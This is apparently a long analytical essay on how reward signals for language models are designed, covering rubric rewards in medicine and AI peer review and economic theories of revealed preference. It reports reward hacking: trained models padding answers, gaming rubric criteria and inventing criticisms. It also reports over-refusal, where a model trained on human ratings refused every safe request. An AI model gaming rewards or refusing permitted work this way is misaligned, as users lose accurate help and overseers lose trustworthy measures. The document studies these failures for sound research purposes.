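The same loss could set a bonus for criticism. Suppose the sound review is better than the gentle one under a reviewing guideline, and that φ is 1 if a review identifies an important flaw and 0 otherwise. The loss for this pair is max(0, 1 + 1.0 − 0.6 − w), or max(0, 1.4 − w), so the smallest weight that brings the loss to zero is 1.4. The designer only has to say which of two reviews is better under the guideline, not how many suggestions one flaw is worth. The required lead of one point is still somewhat arbitrary, since a lead of two would raise the weight to 2.4.

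Mu and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered safe requests | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score combines the first two columns and is low if either one is low. The model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the model trained on human ratings scored 91.7, but the gain came entirely from answering more safe requests. The model trained on human ratings was safer, including on a public set of unsafe prompts, where it scored 99.8% to the other's 96.0%. A developer who cares more about unsafe content than about needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human ratings. The rule-trained model's F1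 lead over the model with no safety training is also too small to rule out chance, given the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8.

The annotators had worked under similar instructions for months, so this was not a case of overriding raters who disagreed with the policy. After the first training run on human ratings, the model refused every safe request in the test set because the data contained too few examples of needless refusals with low ratings. The experiment therefore shows that rules can convey a policy more accurately than ratings do, but it can't show that the policy should prevail over what raters want.

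The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest model judged the propositions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%. Detecting an apology is much easier than deciding whether a reviewer has found a real flaw, so a grader for peer reviews would probably do worse.

### Why sums let easy criteria replace essential ones

Safety rules cover a whole category of requests, but many recent systems use a separate rubric for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. The model labelled each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). The reward is the total weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

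Such a rubric for a peer review might have one essential criterion (the review notices that the experiment has no control group) with weight 1.0, three important ones with weight 0.7 each and three optional ones with weight 0.3 each, for a total of 4.0. A review that misses the absent control group but meets every other criterion scores 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. A review that notices it and meets one important criterion scores 1.7 / 4.0 = 0.43. Across the medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, essential criteria had only about 42% of the total weight, so a response could miss all of them and still earn more than half of the reward.

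Weights and labels do not seem to solve this. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained without the labels scored 38.8% on a medical benchmark, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The pitfall criteria made no difference, perhaps because a language model finds it hard to predict which mistakes another model will make. Giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score produced the best results overall.

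In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model on a weighted sum of medical rubric criteria and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

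The researchers could see the cause before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary and risky test made almost no difference because no criterion prohibited it. A model could therefore drop the key advice, mention one more relevant item, and still earn a much higher reward.

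When a rubric adds up points across criteria, each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. A response may get as many points for reminding a patient to drink water as for correctly deciding whether the patient needs an ambulance, and a model can add the reminder without any medical judgment.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that match stages of a medical consultation. A response earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit for an error such as delaying urgent care, whatever else the response contains. Each group therefore acts as a gate on its own credit, but the rewards for different groups still add up. The table compares this with other changes to the reward.

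| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with a tighter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

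Shorter answers and different weights did not help. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. But a judge's overall score and partial credit within each group both did as well as ProRubric, so the improvement did not depend on strict gates. The successful versions all avoided scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results.

Gating a group of criteria shifts the model's incentive toward improving the weakest one. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third only 20% of the time, independently. If the group is worth one point, awarded only when all three are met, raising the third from 20% to 30% adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 to the average reward. Raising one of the easy criteria from 90% to 100% adds only 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018. In a sum with equal weights, either improvement would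 add 0.033.

A gate can also fail because the model almost never earns the reward. If the model meets the hard criterion only 1% of the time, fewer than one response in a hundred earns the point. The training method in this study compares eight responses to the same prompt, and all eight would fail about 94% of the time, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. The researchers saw a similar problem when they put all the criteria into one group. About two-thirds of the sets of responses had identical rewards, and coverage fell to 33.5. A gate on criticism would have the same problem with a model that almost never criticises, so the designer would first need to use examples to teach the model to criticise, as Taechoyotin and Acuna did with human reviews.

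ProRubric's model still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because adding material still raised the reward across groups. A model trained to imitate example answers reached 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than any version trained on a rubric reward. However, imitation sometimes lowered scores on tests outside medicine. At eight billion parameters, models trained by imitation lost 12 points on a set of difficult science questions, while ProRubric's gained 7.

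With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers could not establish. A peer review shares something with each of these domains, so the result for medicine may not apply to it. Language models also did all the scoring, including on the physicians' criteria.

### What rubrics leave out

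In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar reversal. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge, then had three stronger models compare its answers with the original model's. The stronger models favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but favored the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers had become more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

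They blame the rubrics' criteria. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list every way it might be wrong or long-winded. A requirement that a review contain criticism is also an inclusion criterion, so it needs a matching penalty for false or trivial points.

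*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss to the summing of criteria rather than their content, but the two explanations are compatible. Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered part of the loss, so summing matters. Most of the loss remained, however, and the failure clauses contributed by naming faults that the original criteria had missed. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test a rubric with more penalties, so their evidence about content is correlational.

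The judge can also misapply a good rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge counted as newly met by the model, and measured the share that all three stronger models judged unmet. This share rose from 39% to 65% during medical training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a more accurate one.

In about a third of such cases, the criterion required several things and the judge passed a response that met only some of them. This is a particular problem for gates, which depend on the judge detecting any missing requirement. If a gate requires a flaw, its location and the reason it matters, the judge may open it for a review that mentions only the flaw. In another fifth of the cases, the response only touched on the right topic. For example, a review that says "the statistics could be stronger" might pass a criterion about a specific statistical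 error.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make such shortcuts less profitable. At each training step, they ignore a random 30% or 50% of the criteria and calculate the reward from the rest:

reward = weight of the kept criteria that the response meets / weight of all the kept criteria.

The same selection of criteria applies to all responses to a prompt, so they remain comparable. A variant drops similar criteria together. If three criteria measure nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, separate draws remove all three only 12.5% of the time, while a joint draw removes them 50% of the time.

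Yang and colleagues measured the effect by having a stronger judge score the models on benchmarks not used in training. Late in training, dropout improved these scores by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, though one of the smallest models gained nothing in medicine at the higher dropout rate. Dropout reduced the decline in scores but did not stop it. In science, the largest model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped.

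Dropout takes one line of code and no extra calls to the judge. But on average it leaves the relative value of the criteria unchanged, so it doesn't make an essential criterion count for more than an easy one. A designer who combined dropout with a gate would presumably have to exempt the required criterion, because the gate would have no effect whenever that criterion was dropped.

Rubrics can even introduce the bias that a designer wants to remove. In the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues on supportiveness, social harmony and other values, a language model wrote the judges' rubrics from a request that did not mention sycophancy, yet some of the rubrics discouraged disagreement. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the supportiveness rubric penalised challenging the user's position.

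The 2.95-point rise in inappropriate agreement was an average over 20 values. All 20 rubrics raised it relative to their opposites, and the supportiveness rubric raised it by 6 points. So a designer who replaces votes with a rubric should check the rubric for the same faults, for instance by scoring pairs of responses that differ only in whether they correct a false claim.

### Requiring criticism from AI reviewers

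Two recent systems that write peer reviews use such requirements. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter model to read a paper section by section and keep a log of claims, questions and notes. Part of the model's reward is a completeness score, the average of four checks: whether the review has a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score.

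A review that lists no weaknesses therefore loses a quarter of the completeness score, which is one term in a weighted sum. This is a lenient floor. A single complaint about a typo would satisfy it, though other parts of the reward favour technical depth and criticism based on specific content in the paper. The check may teach the format more than it encourages criticism. Valid reviews rose from 29% of the model's outputs before reinforcement learning to 99% afterwards.

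Under a stricter rule, the system rejects any strength or weakness that cites no entries in the log. This makes the review easier to check but doesn't guarantee that it is correct. Two people audited 120 points from reviews of 30 papers. The cited entries supported 98% of the points, but only 87% of those entries accurately reflected the paper. Overall, 84% of the points passed both checks. Among the failures, the model had misread tables or added its own explanations for results. The audit covered both strengths and weaknesses, so it doesn't give a separate rate for false criticism.

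The model also missed most real errors. Fang and colleagues tested it on 115 papers from an existing dataset, each containing one deliberate logical error. It reported 27% of these errors, compared with 21% for the best alternative, a difference of about seven papers. Sometimes it noted the error in its log but left it out of the review. The completeness score doesn't discourage this, because a review needs only one weakness to earn full marks.

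*ActReview* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a true gate. Its model receives a paper and a type of weakness, such as insufficient theoretical justification, then writes a critique of the paper on that point and suggests revisions. Each training example has its own rubric, which a language model wrote from two reference answers and a range of the model's own attempts, including bad ones. An output that breaks any of the rubric's hard constraints gets zero reward. Otherwise, its reward is a weighted score on the remaining criteria.

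These specific rubrics worked better than a general one. The table shows how a language-model judge scored the model's statements of what was wrong.

| Training | Technical accuracy | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 |
| Plus one fixed rubric for all papers | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| Plus a judge's score with no rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 |
| Plus a rubric for each paper and weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 |

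The fixed rubric did worse than no rubric at all. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that a generic list of criteria performed poorly, because it missed what mattered for each question. Both results count against a general rule that every review must contain criticism. The main weakness of the first comparison is that the same model, GPT-5.4, wrote the specific rubrics, scored outputs during training and judged the results.

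Training did not make this model excessively critical, as measured by the number of critical claims it made. It averaged 1.24 per example, close to the 1.37 in the reference answers, while GPT-5.1 averaged 2.84 from instructions alone. Some of GPT-5.1's extra claims may have been valid points that the human reviewers missed. On 175 held-out examples from 2025 and 2026 papers, 28% of the trained model's outputs contained a technical error and 6% contained a severe one, rates no higher than those of the other systems.

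Ma and colleagues also ran the most direct test of invented criticism, asking the model about 360 weaknesses that the papers did not have. It correctly reported none 78.3% of the time and made up a criticism the rest of the time. When the weakness was real, it gave an answer 95.4% of the time.

Most papers lack most weaknesses, so false criticisms would be common at those rates. If a paper has five of the 30 types of weakness a designer checks for, the model would give an answer for about 4.8 of those five and invent about 5.4 others, so more than half of its criticisms would be false. The training examples all came from weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, so they included no case where the model should have reported no weakness. Adding such cases, with a gate that rewards only reporting no weakness, would directly discourage invented criticism.

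## Whether raters' choices reveal what people want

A gate that withholds reward from gentle reviews overrides the raters who voted for them. This denies the raters what they wanted if they preferred gentle reviews, but corrects an error if they were trying to pick the better review and got it wrong. Economists have argued for decades about when a choice reveals what the chooser wants, and most of their arguments also apply to raters.

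### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour based only on what people buy. Earlier theories had explained purchases by how much satisfaction, or utility, goods gave people, which nobody could measure. Samuelson required only that choices be consistent, so someone who picks x when y is available must never pick y when x is available. If a person's choices pass this test, known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, an economist can summarise them as a ranking, called the person's revealed preference.

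Such a ranking only describes behaviour. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the theory treats a preference as a formal representation of choices, without reference to motives. The theory also concerns one person at a time, whereas a fitted weight pools many people's votes. Even if each rater is perfectly consistent, their combined votes can produce a cycle.

Choices are evidence of welfare only under certain conditions. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who holds that preferences are a useful guide to welfare when they are self-interested, well informed and undistorted. Another condition is that people get what they choose, as buyers usually do. Raters often don't, so a careless vote may have no consequences for them.

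### Duties and mistakes

People sometimes choose what they don't want for themselves. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because of a moral code. An observer who infers their wants from their choices will conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, even though each may care only about their own.

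In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen used the term "commitment" for this kind of motive, which leads a person to choose something despite expecting to be worse off than with an available alternative. In one of his examples, two boys have a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second asks which apple the first would have taken. When the first says the small one, the second tells him he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. But the first boy would have taken the small apple out of politeness, even though he did not want it.

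Raters can vote for reasons other than what they want for themselves. One rater may vote for a harsh review out of respect for scientific standards, despite disliking it. Another may find the harsh review more useful but vote against it out of kindness to the author. The fitted weight on criticism could therefore be higher or lower than the weight that matches what raters want for themselves. Sen objected to economists who used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. The same objection applies to a developer who describes a fitted reward as "human preferences".

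Choices can also rest on mistakes. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (reprinted in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and beyond*, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which show in behaviour, from true preferences, which a person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A rater who votes against a correct criticism because it looks wrong has a manifest preference for the gentler review, but may have a true preference for the harsher one.

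Harsanyi also excluded envy, malice and other antisocial preferences from judgments of social welfare. This is a moral restriction rather than a correction of mistakes, because a scientist who wants a rival's paper to be reviewed unfairly may be well informed.

A designer can partly test for true preferences by telling raters which criticisms experts have confirmed, giving them more time and asking them to vote again. Votes that change were probably based on ignorance or haste. Without such a test, the designer has to assume which choices were mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that a person's behaviour is not enough to identify these mistakes, even if the analyst favours simple explanations. Choices that seem to show what a person wants could also come from someone who consistently chooses what they want least.

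### Which choices to discount

Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), tried to keep choice as the standard of welfare even when people choose inconsistently. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If someone shown a gentle review and a harsh one picks whichever is on the left, the rule ranks neither above the other. They describe it as the most discerning criterion that "never overrules choice".

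The rule is so strict that a rater who prefers the gentle review but slips at random 10% of the time has only a 35% chance of choosing it all ten times. A designer working with real votes would have to tolerate some exceptions.

Bernheim and Rangel also suggest deleting choices that people made when they could not properly take in the information or act on it. For peer reviews, a designer might delete votes cast too quickly for anyone to have read both reviews, or votes from people who could not see the paper. The designer deletes these votes because of the conditions in which people cast them, so the rule must apply whichever review won. Deleting hasty votes only when they went against a critical review would override the raters' preferences.

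Inconsistent behaviour is a particular problem for online platforms. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with an impulsive side and a forward-looking side, on a platform that wants to help but sees only how much the user consumes. Consumption can mislead such a platform, as a simplified version of their argument with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first item a user sees is worth 5, and each later one is worth −1 because the user had better things to do. The forward-looking side decides whether to open the app and would stop after one item, but after each item there is some chance that impulse keeps the user going.

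| Chance of continuing on impulse | Average items per session | Average value of a session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 80% | 5 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | −4 |

As the content becomes more tempting, sessions get longer but less valuable to the user. In the last row, a session does more harm than good, so a user who realises this stops opening the app. The platform's usage data improve steadily until the user suddenly leaves. In the full model, more engagement can also mean more welfare, depending on how the content changes, so the platform can't tell from usage data alone whether users are better or worse off.

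This is a theoretical model, so it shows that the problem can arise but not how common it is. The model probably applies less to paid raters, who have to stop and compare two texts, than to people who tap a thumbs-up during a conversation. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which users liked at first, may be an example.

### The case against correcting preferences

Harsanyi's idea of true preferences and the idea that a platform's user has a forward-looking side both rest on the assumption that people have settled wants beneath their inconsistent choices. Infante and colleagues say there is no good reason to believe this. They call the attempt to recover such wants "preference purification" and argue that it treats people as if a perfectly rational agent were trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

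Infante and colleagues ask readers to imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. The position of the food has nothing to do with Joe's interests, so someone trying to correct his preferences for error would want to know what he would choose without lapses of attention, knowledge, reasoning or self-control. Infante and colleagues invent SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of these limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may still not determine which matters more. If they don't, he can take the more prominent one, as Joe does, without breaking any rule of reasoning. Inconsistent choices alone are therefore not evidence of a mistake.

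Even when people's choices look irrational, it can be hard to know which one to correct. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who were first given the mug wanted $7.12 to sell it. These figures don't show whether the first group valued the mug too little or the second group valued it too much.

Hausman replied that an analyst can sometimes tell what matters to Joe without imagining an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and regrets eating sweets, the analyst has reason to think he would rather have the fruit. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante and colleagues answered that Joe's regrets also depend on context. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. An analyst who relies on the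 regret in front of the mirror has decided that health should count for more than small pleasures, which Joe was trying to decide for himself.

They also doubt that there is an unbiased way to ask. People sometimes choose one option in a direct comparison but put a higher price on the other, and neither method is obviously the biased one. A designer could face the same problem if raters choose the gentle review when comparing the two but score the harsh one higher when they see each separately.

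*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a purified preference is one that fits a coherent set of attitudes, so the account avoids the implausible psychology of an inner reasoner who produces it. But if several coherent sets are possible, one giving more importance to honesty and another to reassurance, the designer cannot use coherence to choose between them.

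Infante and colleagues do accept some corrections. Energy companies may sell the same product at different prices, and customers who pick the more expensive tariff have plainly made a mistake, because they want to pay less and the prices are a matter of fact. A rater who wants the more accurate review but doesn't realise that a criticism is correct makes the same kind of mistake, but one who knows it is correct and would still rather read something gentler does not.

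Analysts may also adjust inconsistent choices to fit the model they need, as long as they don't claim to have found what people really want. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation. Designers could describe overrides such as sign constraints the same way. They can honestly say that they set a weight to zero because their guideline requires it, but they need evidence to claim that raters would want this if they thought about it.

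### What a vote expresses

These disputes mostly concern people choosing things for themselves, but a vote can also be a judgement of quality. Visitors to LMArena who vote on answers to their own questions may well be expressing what they want. The 13 students, however, judged which review had higher overall quality. Even with more votes, the result would reflect what the students consider a good review, not which reviews they would like to receive.

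Raters may also choose the output they think the researchers want. According to Coyne, the researchers behind InstructGPT tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Contractors who wanted to keep such a job had reason to predict the researchers' choices. Coyne adds that instructions to pick "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs do not specify whether raters should apply company policy, their own views or the community's. Different raters may apply different standards, and the reward model then learns from a mixture of them.

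Some votes may not reflect any real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research in which people gave nearly random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later. They propose repeating questions, rewording them and changing the order of the options to see whether raters stay consistent. In an analysis of two datasets of human feedback, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

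Some of those verdicts may have changed only because fewer raters were left to decide close cases. The inconsistent raters may also have held different views from the rest, in which case removing them changed whose opinions counted. Even consistent answers can measure something the researchers did not intend. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative".

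In a large dataset, random votes only pull a weight towards zero, so they cannot turn a liking for criticism into a dislike. The weight can get the wrong sign only if votes are systematically biased, for example because many raters believe the researchers want politeness.

The table sets out how each reading changes what an override means.

| The vote expresses | Evidence that would count against it | Effect of an override |
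| --- | --- | --- |
| A want | The rater chooses differently once informed | The rater gets less of what they want |
| A judgement of quality | Experts find that the losing review was better | The designer rejects the rater's assessment |
| A guess at what the designer seeks | The designer had something else in mind | The designer corrects a misunderstanding |
| No settled view | The rater answers the same question differently | The designer discards noise |

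Overriding a rater's choice needs the most justification when the choice expresses what the rater wants, because people can want something that conflicts with a guideline without being mistaken. If the choice is a judgement about the review, the designer needs evidence that the rater misjudged it. If raters are guessing what the designer wants, the designer already knows the answer and should probably rewrite the instructions.

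### Three votes against a harsh review

Suppose one review of a paper bluntly and correctly states that the main experiment has no control group, while another praises the writing and misses the problem. The paper's author, the editor handling it and a paid annotator all vote for the second review.

The author has a direct interest in the result, so the vote probably expresses a want. It may still rest on a mistake if the author thinks the experiment is sound. The designer can explain the flaw and ask again. If the author then prefers the harsh review, the first vote expressed a manifest preference that differed from the true one. Another author might accept that the flaw is real but keep the same preference because a job application depends on publishing this spring. That preference is informed, so there is no mistake left to correct. The author may regret it if the paper is later retracted,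 but Infante and colleagues would ask why the later view should count for more than the present one. An override would need a different justification, such as the interests of the paper's readers.

The editor needs the review to decide whether to publish, so the editor's vote is closer to a judgement of how useful the review is for that purpose. Of the three votes, a designer should be slowest to dismiss this one. The editor may have found that the harsh review never explained whether the authors could fix the problem. That complaint is compatible with the reviewing guideline and suggests that the reward lacks a feature for explanation. If the editor simply missed the flaw, the expert check will reveal the mistake. An editor may also welcome a favourable review because they have an issue to fill.

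The annotator will not receive or use the review. If the instructions asked for the "better" review, the annotator may have guessed that the company wanted a polite assistant. The designer can test this by asking some annotators which review they think is better and others which one they think the researchers would choose. If both groups give the same answers, and the first group changes its votes after reading a clear guideline, the original votes were probably guesses about what the company wanted, and overriding them would not deny the annotators anything they wanted for themselves.

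All three votes look the same in a preference dataset and push the weight on criticism in the same direction. To tell them apart, a developer has to record who each rater was, what was at stake for them and which question they answered.

### Aligning with a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. People form preferences from reasons and values, and a vote alone doesn't record them. People may also be unable to rank some options that are good in very different ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards.

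Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this but describe it incorrectly. Raters usually answer questions such as how well a response follows its instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements because they concern whether something is good of its kind, not whether it is good for the rater. On this view, votes are data from which a model learns a standard. If so, a negative weight on sound criticism suggests that the votes are a poor measure of the standard for a good reviewer, and a designer who changes the weight is correcting a measurement.

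Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use copyright as an example. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy but poor evidence of what the model should do, since the stories' writers also have a claim. They suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. Similarly, a reviewing standard would have to be acceptable to editors and readers as well as to the authors who receive the reviews.

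They still see a use for rewards fitted to votes. In a narrow task where people readily trade one value against another, a single score can be a reasonable summary. So a guideline could require that sound criticism count in a review's favour, while votes determine how much weight it gets relative to clarity or length.

Their account of current practice describes InstructGPT's contractors well, but not visitors to LMArena. A designer who treats those visitors' votes as failed attempts to apply a guideline assumes that the visitors were trying to follow it.

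Another difficulty is that people may not agree on which standards to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people can agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of every outcome, and that they can use separate systems when a system has little effect on others. Where people haven't agreed, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards they would agree to. This has the same problem that Infante and colleagues raised about purified preferences. A designer must say what people would choose in a situation that never happened, and could easily mistake personal values for the answer.

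A defender of preferences can also reply that standards matter because people want them. Scientists may dislike harsh reviews of their own papers and still want journals to use reviewers who find errors, since they rely on other people's papers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this when they say that everyone might prefer the copyright veto on reflection. The disagreement is then partly about which preferences to collect. A designer could ask scientists to choose between a gentle reviewing system and one that reports every serious flaw, before they know whether it will review their own paper or one they plan to build on. If they chose the stricter system and later voted against its reviews of their own work, both choices would be real preferences, but only the first would be about how a reviewer should behave.

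## Whether designers may override raters

Scientists' advance choice of a strict reviewing system would give a designer some reason to discount their later votes against it, but it would not by itself justify an override. The full argument for one has five premises:

1. The negative weight is real, so raters would vote against sound criticism again.
2. This preference conflicts with the guideline.
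3. The guideline has better authority than the raters on how to perform the role.
4. The proposed override would bring outputs closer to the guideline.
5. The designer is entitled to impose it.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. A designer who is 80% confident of each, for independent reasons, should be about 33% confident of the whole argument.

### Whether the conflict is real

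Designers seldom have good evidence that raters dislike sound criticism. Taechoyotin and Acuna could not have learned this from 130 votes, and a designer who relies on such evidence may be overriding a preference that nobody has. If the apparent preference is only noise, correcting it is easier to defend because it takes nothing away from the raters. But the justification is then statistical, and the designer can't also claim that the guideline outweighed the raters' preference. A statistical justification also favours a correction that more votes could reverse, such as a prior. Designers have better evidence about agreement with false claims, which raters in two large public datasets somewhat favoured.

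Even a rater's real dislike of a response may not conflict with the guideline, because most guidelines contain several principles. Buyl and colleagues imagine someone who tells a chatbot that they feel tired and have trouble concentrating. One answer warns of depression, diabetes or a brain tumour, another gently recommends a doctor, and a third promises that nothing is wrong. Raters who all value accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety can still choose different answers, depending on which principle they put first. In the two safety datasets Buyl and colleagues studied, principles favoured opposite responses in 15% to 20% of pairs.

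Similarly, a rater who rejects a harsh review may be applying the part of a reviewing guideline that calls for courtesy. The designer can reply that finding serious flaws is essential and that courtesy only affects the wording. If the guideline ranks its principles this way, the rater's preference does conflict with it. Otherwise, the ranking is the designer's own, and the designer should not attribute it to the guideline.

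### Whether the guideline deserves more authority

Guideline authors often know more than raters. A reviewing guideline can draw on editors' experience with thousands of papers, whereas each of the 13 students judged about ten pairs of reviews. But people can know which traits matter without knowing how much, as the doctors did in Einhorn's study of biopsies. This is a reason to use a guideline to set the sign of a weight but not its size.

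Guideline authors also have their own interests. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three goals behind it, including maintaining the company's "license to operate". A company may reasonably care about that, but users have no reason to treat a rule that serves that goal as expert advice about what is good for them.

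The effects on third parties are a better argument in peer review, because most people who rely on a paper never vote on its reviews. Suppose each criticism costs the author 5 in time and distress. A correct criticism saves readers 20 by keeping an error out of the literature, while an incorrect one costs them 10 by delaying a sound result. If a proportion q of criticisms are correct, the average value of a criticism is

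20q − 10(1 − q) − 5 = 30q − 15,

which is positive only if more than half are correct. Authors' votes might reflect only the cost of 5. But readers' interests don't justify criticism of any quality. In the earlier example based on the model that Ma and colleagues trained, about 47% of the criticisms would be correct, so on these numbers readers and authors together would be slightly better off without them.

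Raters may also have noticed a fault in the guideline. Their votes are weaker evidence of a fault if they would probably have voted the same way under a sound guideline. Suppose a designer is 90% sure that the guideline is right to demand criticism. Authors might have an 80% chance of showing a dislike of criticism if the guideline is right and a 95% chance if it is wrong. Seeing this dislike should lower the designer's confidence only to 88%. For experts with no stake in the paper, the chances might be 10% and 80%. The same dislike among them should lower the designer's confidence to 53%, which is too low for an override.

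User complaints have led OpenAI to change course. The company acknowledged that people had asked it to improve "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" (OpenAI, 2026). If it had treated every vote against a refusal as a rater's mistake, it would have discarded evidence of this problem. Votes alone can't show whether the fault was in the company's rules or in how its models applied them.

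### Whether the override would work

A designer who correctly judges that raters' preferences are flawed can still choose a reward that makes the outputs worse. Equal reward weights left REMOR-U's reviews full of praise, and a bonus for each critical point can reward trivial complaints.

Even if the designer was aiming at the right standard, a crude override should be judged by the model's outputs, because those are what people reading the reviews get. To justify the override, a model trained with it has to beat an otherwise identical model trained without it in a blinded comparison by experts. If it loses, the raters may still have been wrong about criticism, but this way of correcting them is no better than following their preferences.

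### Paternalism, laundered preferences and merit goods

Being right does not entitle a designer to impose an override. A doctor who correctly believes that a patient needs an operation still has to ask for consent. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with people's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Overriding a paid annotator is rarely paternalistic, because the annotator will never use the output. Overriding an author's vote isn't paternalistic either if the purpose is to protect readers. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a competent adult's freedom in order to prevent harm to others, but not for the adult's own good. Training a companion chatbot to disagree with its users because flattery is bad for them is a much clearer case of paternalism.

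Mill also discussed someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn the person, a bystander may pull them back, since they presumably don't want to fall into the river. If there is time, and the harm is not certain, the bystander should warn them and let them decide. Philosophers call this soft paternalism. A chatbot nearly always has time to warn, so Mill's example supports telling users about a flaw in their plan but not refusing to help with it.

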